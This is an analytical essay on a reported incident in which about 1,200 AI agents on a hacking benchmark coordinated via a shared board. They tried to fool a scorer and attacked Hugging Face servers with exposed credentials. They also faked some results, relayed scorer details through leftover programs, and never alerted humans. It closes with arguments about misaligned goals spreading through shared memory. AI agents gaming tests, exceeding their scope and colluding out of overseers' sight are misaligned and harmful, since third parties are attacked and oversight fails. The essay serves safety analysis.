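The example keeps the average fixed, but communication can also raise it. An agent that would never have thought of an attack might join one that others had started. Tests that really isolated the agents would then underestimate the average too.

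### How 1,200 agents came to share a message board

The July test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that each run had its own container, an isolated environment for running programs. But all the agents installed software through the same internal service, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

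A second account comes from two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on the shared service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

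Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. However, they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject a string obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents, believing it did, spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

Some agents hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for the site exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. Others reproduced the method, and hundreds dropped their earlier projects. The share of agents on the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets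 for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories.

An agent's chance of joining evidently depended a great deal on what other agents had just discovered, and no rate measured on isolated agents would have captured that dependence.

### Why the agents joined

The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

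Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One cited other agents' participation as a reason to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a dataset from a compromised system, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and a search of the records found at most six that had considered it.

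The agents also divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to that agent. Coordination sometimes broke down. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scoring. Several agents left small programs that would send a message to the board when the scorer opened their files. One of these messages revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that set it up had already stopped, but later agents could use the information. An inability test that isolates every attempt would miss what agents can achieve by passing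 information to later ones.

Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressured them. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had less to lose.

The investigators were unsure about much of this. Most records were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents, and a highly persistent research model had powered nearly all the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. They hadn't had time to check its list of motives carefully. Agents had also faked results in at least 7% of the records, though all the fakes the investigators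 found were small experiments.

They also don't know why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. If those agents hadn't stopped, the attack might have gone further. OpenAI limited the period that the outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

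### What earlier runs left behind

Successive runs also affected one another. About ten hours after the first request for help, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research and sent out hundreds of assignments.

OpenAI found that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. On 6 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the shared service, the company switched to a fresh copy, which erased this earlier message board. Agents built a new one two days later. Erasing the messages couldn't undo the effect of training on the weights. OpenAI's review found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training had then reinforced the habit. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier board was in use.

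On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. Because of this stored material, their runs were new but did not start from the same position as those of the first agents in early July.

### A faulty test environment and a single event

The incident doesn't refute the arithmetic for independent runs. If the containers had really been isolated, OpenAI could have estimated the risk run by run, so one can blame the test environment. But a developer who uses that arithmetic needs evidence that the isolation holds against agents actively looking for a way around it. Persistence had helped OpenAI's long-running model escape its sandbox, and the agents in this incident had days to try. In ordinary use, developers often connect agents on purpose, through shared code, documents or memory.

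OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the agents also had reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the rate at which a model compromised out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

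That is a large improvement, but it applies per run. If the safeguards reduced each agent's chance of starting an attack from 10% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents starts one would still be about 70%. The safeguards should also make the other agents less likely to follow it, and a group test could measure by how much.

OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its data support part of this explanation. No model had ever solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Ordinary deployments might rarely combine all these conditions, though office work does include impossible requests.

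The individual behaviours involved in the incident were more common than the full combination. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. METR adds that other companies' agents have also used improvised boards. OpenAI found that, over one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, while the more serious kind rose sharply.

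We still have only one attack on this scale, and its 700 participants aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence. When an event happens once in some period, the 95% confidence interval for its average rate runs from about one every forty such periods to more than five per period. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". That is a reasonable view of its severity, but we can't use it to estimate how often to expect another.

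### Goals that spread through shared memory

The agents in July mostly shared methods. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 Redwood Research post, Alex Mallen worries that agents could also share goals, and that the most dangerous goals would spread best.

Mallen considers a long-term memory that many instances, or running copies, of an AI can read and write. Occasionally, an instance may adopt a goal that involves gaining influence over a long period. It then has a reason to use the memory to make later instances share that goal. An instance that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. Long-term goals that involve gaining influence are therefore more likely to be passed on, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

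In his example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds with some trivial change, but occasionally writes a note encouraging later instances to secretly improve AI welfare. As the notes accumulate, this concern could become strong enough that the AI tries to take power over the company, perhaps by corrupting the training data for future models.

A little arithmetic shows why an initially rare goal could matter. Suppose each note reaches 20 later sessions, and in each of them there is a probability q that the agent adopts the goal and writes a note of its own. One such session then leads to an average of

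R = 20q

more. If q is 10%, R is 2, and the tenth round adds about 1,000 sessions. If q is 2.5%, R is 0.5, and the goal dies out after an average of two sessions, including the first. An agent that wants its goal to survive can try to raise R by putting the note where more sessions will read it, or by wording it more persuasively.

Mallen suggests countermeasures that partly restore the isolation the memory removed. Developers could keep several separate memories, delete them periodically, or use a monitor that can't read them. Such a monitor couldn't pick up the goal from the notes, but it might lack the context to recognise a harmful action.

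People have already carried something similar, as text, between chats that had no shared memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recounts Adele Lopez's description of "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in conversation. These personas tended to persuade users to bring them back in other chats, to share "seed prompts" that let other people do the same, and to post definitions of the persona online. The personas that asked to be shared were the ones other people were likely to encounter, so their spread doesn't require any stable goal inside the model. Their spread still shows that resetting a chatbot doesn't isolate its conversations if users can copy text between them.

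Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example of it. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that the selection of memories would usually favour short-term goals. If developers keep the notes that help with tasks, they will tend to drop a note that serves a hidden long-term goal in favour of one that raises scores immediately. Selecting for success on six-month projects would allow only about two rounds a year. The commenter also doubts that anyone could write a text memory that turned a current model into a schemer, even by searching for one, because the model's weights would stay the same. In the near term, the commenter expects the spread of faults already seen in training, such as careless work or cheating on tests.

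A defender of Mallen's argument replies that work done in deployment persists after an episode ends, so an agent that cares about a project has a reason to influence the later instances that will continue it. In training, by contrast, almost nothing the agent does affects the world after the episode. The commenter accepts that long-term reasoning is more natural in deployment but still expects text memories to be fairly benign. Neither side has data on memories shared by many agents over months.

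The July incident fits the commenter's expectation better than Mallen's. Most of what spread was ways to cheat on a test, and nearly all the agents whose motives the investigators examined were seeking information about the scorer. Some agents' willingness to help the "collective" is closer to Mallen's concern, because they accepted worse outcomes for themselves to benefit agents that would outlast them. But the research model's training had encouraged it to collaborate, which could explain much of this behavior even if the agents had no lasting goal.

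The work could also continue without a lasting goal, since an agent that wanted only to pass its own test could still continue the others' work. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and began using the first group's method for proving who had written a message.
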